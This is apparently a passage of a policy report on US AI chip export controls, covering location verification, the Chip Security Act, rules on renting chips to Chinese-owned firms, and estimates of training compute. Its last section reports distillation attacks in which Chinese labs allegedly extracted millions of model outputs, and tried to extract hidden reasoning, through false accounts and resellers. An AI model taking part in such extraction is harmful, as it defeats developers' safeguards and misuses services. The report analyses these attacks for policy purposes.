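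- **Choosing the method.** At first, each responsible firm should be free to use the method it prefers. After a test period, BIS could require the methods it finds most suitable or keep the choice open.

Central reporting would make it possible to keep tracking chips after they are resold. The chip designer already has the serial numbers and could manage the reporting most easily, but it would have a conflict of interest because it would be reporting on its own customers. Using a third party certified by BIS would reduce that conflict only if the third party did not depend on chip designers for its income.

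CSET thinks the system would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but judges that the method's shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. That seems right. Most chips that reply promptly will belong to honest owners, so the system's value depends on what investigators do about chips that reply late or not at all.

### How much it would cost

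CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in an earlier paper, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The gap probably comes from what each scheme includes. IAPS estimated the cost of software that uses features already on the chips. A worldwide system also needs landmark servers, and Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over four years, $1 million would pay for only ten such servers.

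The lower estimate could hold if the scheme used few servers or borrowed existing ones. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that the office would not have to build a network from scratch. But CSET's design also includes a certified operator, a record of every chip's intended location and inspectors to investigate leads. None of these is part of a software update, and the inspectors' costs would grow with the number of false alarms.

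The highest figure for the servers, $12.5 million, would buy about 400 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. That is a tiny fraction of the number smugglers are thought to move in a year.

A bill to require such checks would also cost the government an estimated $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The money would pay for 10 full-time BIS employees to finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress.

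The same document estimates that mandatory duties would cost firms under $214 million a year, but this covers only firms that need no licence and would have to answer requests for information. It leaves out the cost of the location checks themselves, so it isn't evidence that the checks would be cheap for industry. The budget office did not count that cost because nobody is entitled to an export licence, so its rules don't treat a new licence condition as a mandate.

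### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. On 28 June Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the sponsors, offered the text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The terms described here come from his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

The amendment would require exported AI chips for data centres, and computers that contain them, to have a "chip security mechanism". The name suggests a component, but the definition is much wider and allows:

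- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered firm or another that Commerce finds reliable, with continuous US control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal
- timed signals using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

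Commerce could require different methods for different regions and firms. For example, it might accept an American cloud company's statements about the chips in its data centre in Japan, but require timed signals and audits from a Malaysian company.

The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States. Chips that a smuggler bought there would therefore not be covered, unless the maker had put the software on everything it sold. Central processors, network switches and chips not meant for data centres would also be exempt.

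| Step | Deadline after enactment | If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the methods it plans to propose | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with checks required on exported chips | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | 2 years | End of 2028 |
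| Last date to require stronger methods after that assessment | Up to 2 years later | End of 2030 |

Rehman notes that the first version of the bill set a shorter deadline, requiring a mechanism within 180 days. It also required Commerce to adopt suitable stronger methods, which the later text only permits.

A change to the reporting requirement matters more to an export-control office. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make firms tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" this requirement. If Commerce left it out, firms could carry out the checks and BIS might not hear about the failures.

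The registry is also optional. Commerce could record each chip's location and current end user, and could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to provide the necessary information. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory. The case for this is strong because BIS could make little use of the other checks without a record of where chips are supposed to be.

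Commerce could waive the requirements after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It would have to find that the checks unduly burdened US competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

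### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act and another chip bill joined the MATCH Act in the defence bill for fiscal 2027. In July 2026, Beijing protested against the plan to include all three (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

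The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The negotiators softened the MATCH Act, so the tracking terms may also differ from those of June. Neither chamber had passed the negotiated text by 9 December.

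### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip firms including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the SIA and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passed any law.

Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, gives a different account of Nvidia's position. He said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The claim therefore rests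 on Foster's memory of private discussions, and he wants the bill to pass.

There is better evidence that Nvidia could build the feature. In 2025 independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found in Nvidia's documents that the processors already contain the necessary key. Some critics object that major chip redesigns take two or three years, but the June text does not direct Commerce to require any physical change to hardware.

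Nvidia has since developed fleet-management software, which customers install themselves. According to Reuters reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, it can estimate a chip's location about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation by timing messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia described the software as a way to monitor the "health, integrity, and inventory" of chips. The software does not settle the argument, because a customer with something to hide would not install it.

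Foster and the SIA may both be partly right. The H100 demonstration showed that it is feasible to make a chip sign a message and to time the reply. Nobody has tried the method on several hundred thousand chips, some of them owned by people determined to evade it. The 210-day assessment in the June text would give the industry much of the review it asked for. A useful assessment would include a trial at data centres in several countries and publish how often honest owners' chips failed the check. Without that figure, BIS would struggle to decide how many inspectors it needed to follow up the failures.

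Other critics doubt that tracking is worthwhile even if it works. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that it would create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trusted US firms while doing little to stop smuggling. He prefers stricter customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud services and diplomacy with allies. These would all help, but most vetting happens before a sale. If the charges in the Supermicro case are true, the buyer passed vetting and then diverted the servers.

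### Privacy and "kill switches"

Nvidia's public objections have focused on trust. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company said the chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. It worries that foreign customers might think tracked chips are compromised and buy from Huawei instead.

Timing a chip's reply to a server does not require a kill switch or a backdoor. It shows which chip replied and roughly how far away it could be, but does not reveal the data the chip is processing. For a licensed chip, BIS already has the address from the license application.

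Under the June text, nothing in the bill may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully weakens its cybersecurity. (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, states that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. This overstates the clause, which means only that this law does not oblige Commerce to require them. Another clause preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other export-control laws, so the text does not give foreign customers a guarantee against kill switches.

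The registry raises more serious privacy questions than the signals do, because it could link every exported chip to its current user. The June text applies the confidentiality rules of existing export-control law to this information. It also requires Commerce to explain how the checks would work in countries with strict data laws, but sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the records.

Leaving out kill switches weakens enforcement, because a smuggled chip that failed every check would still work. When Foster first described his plans to Reuters in 2025, he wanted to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect. This would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also give foreign buyers reason to worry that Washington could turn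 off their data centres.

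## Finding out who uses chips remotely

A company in Beijing that could not legally buy a chip can use it over a network while the chip sits in Malaysia and passes every location check. Until November 2026, US export rules rarely prevented this. To police it now, an export-control office depends on the companies that rent out chips to know who their customers are.

### Why renting was outside the rules

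The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that had asked about cloud computing that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and BIS would not normally treat it as the exporter of the data that customers produced. But a provider could need a licence to send customers controlled software or manuals, and US persons could not knowingly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

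Part of the opinion depended on whether a provider could know who was using a given computer. Under one licence exception, exporters could ship computers without a licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. The company said that cloud software sends each job to whatever machine is free, so nobody could tell which customer was using which machine. BIS agreed that the restriction did not apply in those circumstances. That reasoning applies poorly to today's AI clouds, because a customer training a large model usually reserves a fixed group of chips for weeks, and the provider knows which ones.

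The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same reading to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends data and gets results, but never receives a copy of the program. BIS therefore saw no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government and the program contained controlled encryption.

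Neither opinion was about AI chips, which BIS did not restrict until 2022. From then on, a Chinese firm needed a licence to buy an H100 but not to rent one in another country.

### The new control, step by step

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. It controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese-owned firms, and so avoids a direct control on the rental service. A licence is necessary if all of the following are true:

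1. The items are AI chips under 3A090 or computers containing them under 4A090, or certain related products, software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately does not count.
2. Someone exports the items, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. This party needs the licence, whether it is a chip designer, a reseller or the data centre itself.
3. That party has "knowledge" that the items will go into a data centre that provides the computing power described in the next two steps.
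4. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.
5. It goes, directly or indirectly, to a company that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
6. The work is not a commercial recommender system.

BIS reviews the applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, the control still applies when the chips are built into a foreign product, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little US content is not available.

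"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. This duty is wider than the licence requirement. A Japanese customer with a 30% Chinese shareholder may not trigger the licence requirement, but the provider must still find out about the shareholder. The chip seller has a harder task, because it must learn about its customer's customers, and a cloud company may not want to show a supplier its client list.

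The control also covers later changes of use, because the EAR treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chips do not move. For example, if a data centre in Japan buys chips to serve Japanese banks and later decides to rent enough of them to a Chinese-owned firm to trigger the control, it needs a licence before the rental begins. This applies even if the data centre bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. BIS can therefore hold the current owner responsible when the first buyer has disappeared, although some of these owners may never have dealt with a US regulator.

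### Renting 700 chips, then 800

The simplest example is a data centre in Japan, because AI chips now need a licence anyway for five countries, including Malaysia. The customer, a Singapore software firm with a parent in Shanghai, wants to train a language model on H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each.

- 700 chips × 15,832 = 11,082,400, which is 917,600 below the limit.
- 800 chips × 15,832 = 12,665,600, which is 665,600 above it.

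The data centre can supply the first order without a licence under section 744.24, but not the second. The largest order that stays within the limit is 757 H100s, or 333 of the newer B200s.

The limit applies to the computing power available at one time, not to the total used. A customer could use 757 H100s for a year without exceeding it. DeepSeek's V3, trained on 2,048 H800s in under two months, would take about five months on 757 H100s if training time grew in proportion. A model that needed 100 times as much computing as V3 would take about 40 years. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to the largest training runs, but would only have delayed a model like V3.

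### Splitting the order

The Singapore firm could also try to get its 800 chips in two lots of 400. Each lot would have a TPP of 6,332,800, a little over half the limit.

| How the customer splits the order | Is it over the limit? | What someone has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites that one provider runs as a single system | Yes | How the sites are connected, which the provider knows |
| Two sites of one provider with no connection | Probably not | Whether the customer connects them itself |
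| Two subsidiaries of the same parent, at one site | Yes | The ultimate parent of each subsidiary |
| Two unrelated Chinese firms, at one site | Depends on how BIS adds up customers | Whether the firms are really unrelated |
| Two unrelated providers | Probably not | What the other provider has rented out |

The first two rows depend on the term "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. An operator could do this honestly, to keep its records clear, or to evade the limit by offering the same customer just under that amount at each site.

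BIS's explanation of the rule could support either counting unrelated customers separately or adding them together. In one place it refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese parent, and in others to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, a data centre could serve ten Chinese firms with 700 H100s each and need no licence. If it adds them together, two firms with 400 each would exceed the limit. Providers need a clear answer before they can design their checks. Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on both the limit and how customers' use is added up.

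Splitting the order between two providers is the hardest to detect. Neither provider needs a licence, so BIS receives no application, and neither can see the other's contracts. Splitting the order does make it harder to train one model, because links between distant sites are usually slower than those inside one building. But copies of a finished model can run independently at separate sites, so a firm that only wants to serve its users loses very little.

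BIS could reduce this problem by requiring providers to report smaller rentals. If the reporting threshold were 3,000,000 TPP (about 190 H100s), both providers would have to name the customer and its ultimate parent, and BIS could add the two rentals together. A customer could still split its order five ways, but it would need more contracts and more front companies.

### Recommender systems

The exception for recommender systems is hardest to apply to Chinese firms that also develop language models. ByteDance, for example, runs the short-video apps TikTok and Douyin and trains its own language models. A provider can't tell from the company's name or parent whether a particular group of chips is for the apps or the language models.

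The exception could also help a customer avoid the limit. If recommender work does not count, a firm could rent 1,500 H100s, say that 800 are for its recommender and keep the other 700 for a language model. The provider would have a written statement covering the 800 chips, but the customer could switch them to other work overnight.

The more chips a customer claims to need, the more evidence a provider could ask for. A retailer that says it needs 800 chips to recommend products should be able to say how many shoppers it has, how often it retrains the system and what it used before. A shop with 50,000 customers would struggle to explain such an order, though the answers would not prove what the chips are used for.

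### Services that began before the rule

Some data centres were already renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-owned firms when BIS published the rule. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

That is very little time, because the normal limit for processing an application is also 90 days. A data centre that applied on 9 December could wait until 9 March without any official missing a deadline. Operators must have the licence by 17 February, not just have applied for it, so BIS will need either to process these cases unusually fast or to say what happens to firms still waiting.

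BIS and the operators may also disagree about whether past rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese-owned firms. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion has reason to argue that its service was lawful. It may also hesitate to describe that service in a licence application if BIS could use the information against it. BIS would probably get better information by promising not to penalise past rentals that operators disclose in full than by relying on the deadline alone.

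### What a cloud provider can see

A provider's records are good evidence of how much a customer rents and weaker evidence of who is behind the customer.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers | The customer's name, address and stated owners | A front company's papers may be genuine |
| Payments | Which bank account pays, and in which country | A parent can pay through another subsidiary |
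| Reservations | The number and type of chips, and for how long | The customer may have more chips elsewhere |
| Log-ins and outside traffic | Where users seem to be, and how much data moves | Users can route their traffic through another country |
| Traffic between chips and power use | Whether the chips are working on one large job or many small ones | Different kinds of model can produce similar patterns |

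Cloud providers keep much less information on ordinary accounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that when Commerce asked providers in 2021 what they collected, commenters replied that there was no standard set of data, though an email address and a payment method were normally necessary. But a provider would want to know whether a customer reserving 800 H100s could pay, because at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the customer would owe about $1.2 million a month.

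The company behind the 2009 opinion told BIS that it could not see which application a customer was running. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use information they mostly have already, without looking at the customer's data or code, to tell how much computing power a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference. Training tends to keep all the chips busy together for long periods, with heavy traffic between them, while the inference load from a public chatbot rises and falls with the number of people using it.

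That would help an office estimate what a customer could build, but not what the customer would use it for. A language model for customer service and one for military planning can use the same chips in the same pattern. A provider may also struggle to tell a large recommender system from a language model. Some AI chips can also encrypt data while they process it, so that even the provider's engineers cannot read it.

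### The customer behind the customer

All these records describe the party that signed the contract, which may only be an intermediary. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company from the smuggling cases, and the data centre belongs to YTL, a Malaysian group. If the report is right, YTL's tenant was a Malaysian company with a Singapore parent. The company register would have shown the tenant and its parent but not Alibaba, because Alibaba was a customer rather than an owner.

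BIS has since put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other companies on the Entity List. In November 2026 Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve them. The ministry responsible checked its records and found that one of the listed firms, an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, did not operate in Malaysia. Operators can follow such advice quickly and cheaply, but it only works against companies that investigators have already identified, so it would miss a new intermediary.

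The November rule covers "indirect" access, so a provider that identifies only the reseller risks breaking it. The provider could require the reseller to name its large customers, then compare their orders with the reseller's total. If a reseller rented 2,000 H100s and its named customers used 1,100, the provider should ask about the other 900, which are enough to exceed the limit. The reseller could invent customers to fill the gap, but an auditor could contact a few of them to check. Resellers worry that a provider in direct contact with their customers will take those customers, so an independent auditor may get better cooperation.

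### Customer identification for every foreign account

In January 2024 Commerce proposed a much broader system of checks. Its main purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, which they could rent under false names and quickly replace. US providers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal covered any service on which customers can run software they choose, so it applied to ordinary web servers as well as AI chips.

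A second part, on AI, would have required a provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew "results or could result in" the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Because of the words "could result", providers would have had to judge what a customer might do later. The executive order behind this part set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to reach it, so the reports proposed in 2024 would have missed almost every customer near the limit in the November 2026 rule.

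Commerce would have exempted providers with good programmes for preventing abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on such programmes, including one that a consortium of providers could run. A consortium could also help with split orders if its members were allowed to compare large customers.

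The proposal was still not final in the March 2025 copy that AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarises. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that the AI reports depended on. The identity checks depended on an order he had issued himself in January 2021.

### Checks for large customers only

Academic proposals have focused on customers who rent enough computing power to train leading models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim borrow "know your customer" checks from banking. The government would set a threshold for computing power and revise it as technology changed. Providers would verify customers who exceeded it, keep records and report high-risk customers, but most users would be unaffected.

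They also point out that a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas a government can do little about a chip once it has shipped. Their scheme would give an office both information and a way to act on it, but only if someone had identified the customer correctly.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States. A licence would be needed for the Singapore firm with the Shanghai parent to rent 800 H100s in Japan, but might not be if it rented them in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify the customer.

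The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would deal with this by adding remote access by foreign persons to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, wherever the chips were, instead of having to treat it as a new use of an exported chip. The change would also make the policy easier to defend if a provider challenged the November rule in court.

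The bill would give BIS a power and leave the details to regulations. BIS would still have to choose a limit, decide how to add up customers and work out what providers must check.

| Scheme | Which providers | Which customers | What it would tell an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Data centres abroad with covered chips, including foreign-owned ones | Chinese-owned and similar firms above 12,000,000 TPP | Details of rentals that need a licence |
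| 2024 proposal | US providers and their foreign resellers | All foreign customers, with extra reports on large AI training | Who holds an account, and some training runs |
| Egan and Heim | Providers of large-scale computing power | Those above an adjustable threshold | High-risk customers and unusual growth |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later regulations | Foreign persons that BIS chooses to cover | Depends on later regulations |

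### Cost and privacy

Cloud firms objected to the 2024 proposal mainly because it covered so many people. Most commenters on an earlier version expected substantial costs, and some doubted that it would work, because skilled hackers can get past identity checks. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about harm to businesses and to users who want sensitive information kept private. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that collecting and sharing customer data would create new privacy risks and make US providers less competitive.

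These objections are much weaker against a scheme limited to large customers. A provider that had to verify a student renting one server for an afternoon might spend more on the check than it earned from the rental. Renting 758 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $1.1 million a month, so a $20,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would cost the provider less than 2% of the first month's income. The people affected would mostly be companies, whose owners have a weaker claim to anonymity than private users.

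Checking that chips run a recommender is intrusive even for large customers, because their software and training data may be trade secrets. The measurements Heim and colleagues describe would be less intrusive but may not distinguish a recommender from a language model well enough. BIS could make the exception easier to check by requiring customers to keep recommender work on separate chips and let an independent auditor inspect it.

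### Will customers go elsewhere?

Commenters also warned Commerce that foreign customers would leave American providers for foreign ones. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen advised BIS to go ahead with customer identity checks but postpone the AI reports until allies had agreed to similar rules, because reports from US providers alone could push both honest and dishonest developers abroad. They also asked BIS to explain more clearly which risks the reports were meant to address.

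The November rule addresses part of this objection because it applies to the chips, so a Japanese or Emirati provider with 800 H100s faces the same limit as an American company operating in Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips on countries that tolerate evasion. Customers can still move to several providers that each stay below the limit, or to one that uses Huawei chips, though Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's.

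Chinese firms that rent chips abroad can also try to buy their own. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, as it now does with large rentals abroad. If BIS approves a rental in Japan, the provider can report what the customer reserves and end the service if the customer breaks the terms. After a sale to the same firm in China, BIS has to rely on the buyer's promises and whatever access the Chinese government allows. For the same amount of computing power, an office that cares most about knowing who uses the chips would usually prefer the rental.

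## Learning what model developers build, with which chips and for whom

When BIS reviews a large chip rental by a Chinese AI company, it has to judge what the company would build with the chips and who would use it. The company's earlier models are usually the best evidence. US officials can't inspect a developer in Beijing, so they have to infer most of this from information available outside the company.

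### Facts that bear on a control

| Fact | Why it matters | Evidence from outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | Shows what a chip limit prevents or only delays | Technical papers, data-centre power | Papers rarely count experiments and failed runs |
| Compute used to run models | Limits how many users a model can serve | User numbers, prices | Closed developers rarely publish a model's size |
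| Source of chips | Shows where controls leak | Papers, published code, tenders | A paper may name the chip but not its owner |
| Ownership and military customers | Can decide a licence application | Company registers, procurement records | Armed forces keep sensitive contracts secret |
| Security of model weights | A thief gets the model without needing the chips to train it | Audits, criminal cases | Nobody reports a theft they haven't noticed |
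| Public release of weights | Published weights fall outside the EAR | Download sites | Easy to see, but nobody can reverse it |
| Use of other firms' model outputs | A developer may achieve more than its chips suggest | Logs of the firm whose model it copied | Usually only the accuser has the logs |

Model weights are easy to move. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI of Beijing released in July 2025, has about a trillion of them. At 8 bits each, they take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Insiders are a known risk. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

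The source of a developer's chips can be hard to establish, even after a public accusation. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in July 2026, days after the company released Kimi K3. Whether Moonshot broke US rules depends on how it got the chips. Buying them would have required a licence, but renting them abroad was mostly legal until November.

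### Estimating the training compute of Kimi K2

Analysts usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

Training compute = 6 × active weights × training tokens

Active weights are the weights a model uses to process a given token. Processing the token takes two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust each of these weights takes about four more operations per token.

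For Kimi K2, the estimate goes as follows:

1. Moonshot's technical report gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens.
2. 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. Moonshot said it used H800s but not for how long. DeepSeek reported both the tokens and the chip time for its V3 model, and its chips achieved about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed.
4. At the same 35%, K2 took about 2.4 million chip-hours, or about 49 days on 2,048 H800s.

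The number of operations for the main training run is probably right to within about 30%, if Moonshot's figures are true. Anyone can count the weights in the published model, but only Moonshot can confirm the number of tokens. The chip time is less certain. It ranges from 1.9 million hours, if the chips achieved 45% of their peak speed, to 3.3 million hours, if they achieved 25%.

The total compute behind the model is much harder to estimate, because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and small experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not end up in a released model. If Moonshot worked similarly, the total could be several times the 3.0 × 10²⁴ for the main run.

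DeepSeek's much-quoted cost figure of $5.6 million for V3 has the same limitation. The company multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is plausible for one training run but far below the cost of developing the model.

Running a popular model can soon take more compute than training it. K2 needs about 64 billion operations to process each token. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute in 47 days as K2's main training run did. An office that looks only at training would therefore miss much of what a developer does with its chips.

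### Satellite images, tenders and tests

If a developer publishes neither the size of its model nor the number of training tokens, analysts can start from its data centres to estimate the computing power used for training. Satellite images show cooling units, generators and substations, from which analysts can roughly estimate a site's power supply. At about 1.6 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and losses, a 100-megawatt site could run about 62,500 chips. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This is an upper limit, because the images do not show whether the building is full, whether it contains AI chips or which company uses them.

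Procurement records can help show who a developer's customers are. Some Chinese military units and universities publish tenders and contract awards, and a contract with a developer is good evidence that the developer has a military customer. A tender that only asks for a DeepSeek model is much weaker evidence, because anyone can download the model and a local contractor may install it without DeepSeek knowing.

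American developers sometimes learn about military users from their own logs. Chinese military researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. A month earlier, TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* described the use of American models' outputs as training data. An export-control office could learn a lot from such logs about what a foreign military needs AI for, but only from users the developer has identified.

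Government evaluators can measure a model's abilities. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model was ahead on nearly all of them. The evaluators could run DeepSeek's models on their own machines because the company had published the weights. To test a closed model, they have to use its public service or ask the developer for help.

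Developers also test their rivals' models. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and supports export controls, so BIS would benefit from having government evaluators repeat the test.

### Copied outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026, American developers accused Chinese developers of distilling American models at scale through false accounts and resellers.

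The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, which attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises a later Anthropic report that named seven Chinese developers. In late September OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract the hidden reasoning its models do before they answer. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) gives the scale of that campaign.

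| Accuser and date | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Companies and researchers it did not name | Over 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges |
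| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot | 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts |

The evidence for these accusations varies. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence that Moonshot was responsible.

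China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes the statement as Beijing's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3. A Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

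On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) went further than the companies. It accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation and called the practice the "critical core" of their model development. The three US agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by copying.

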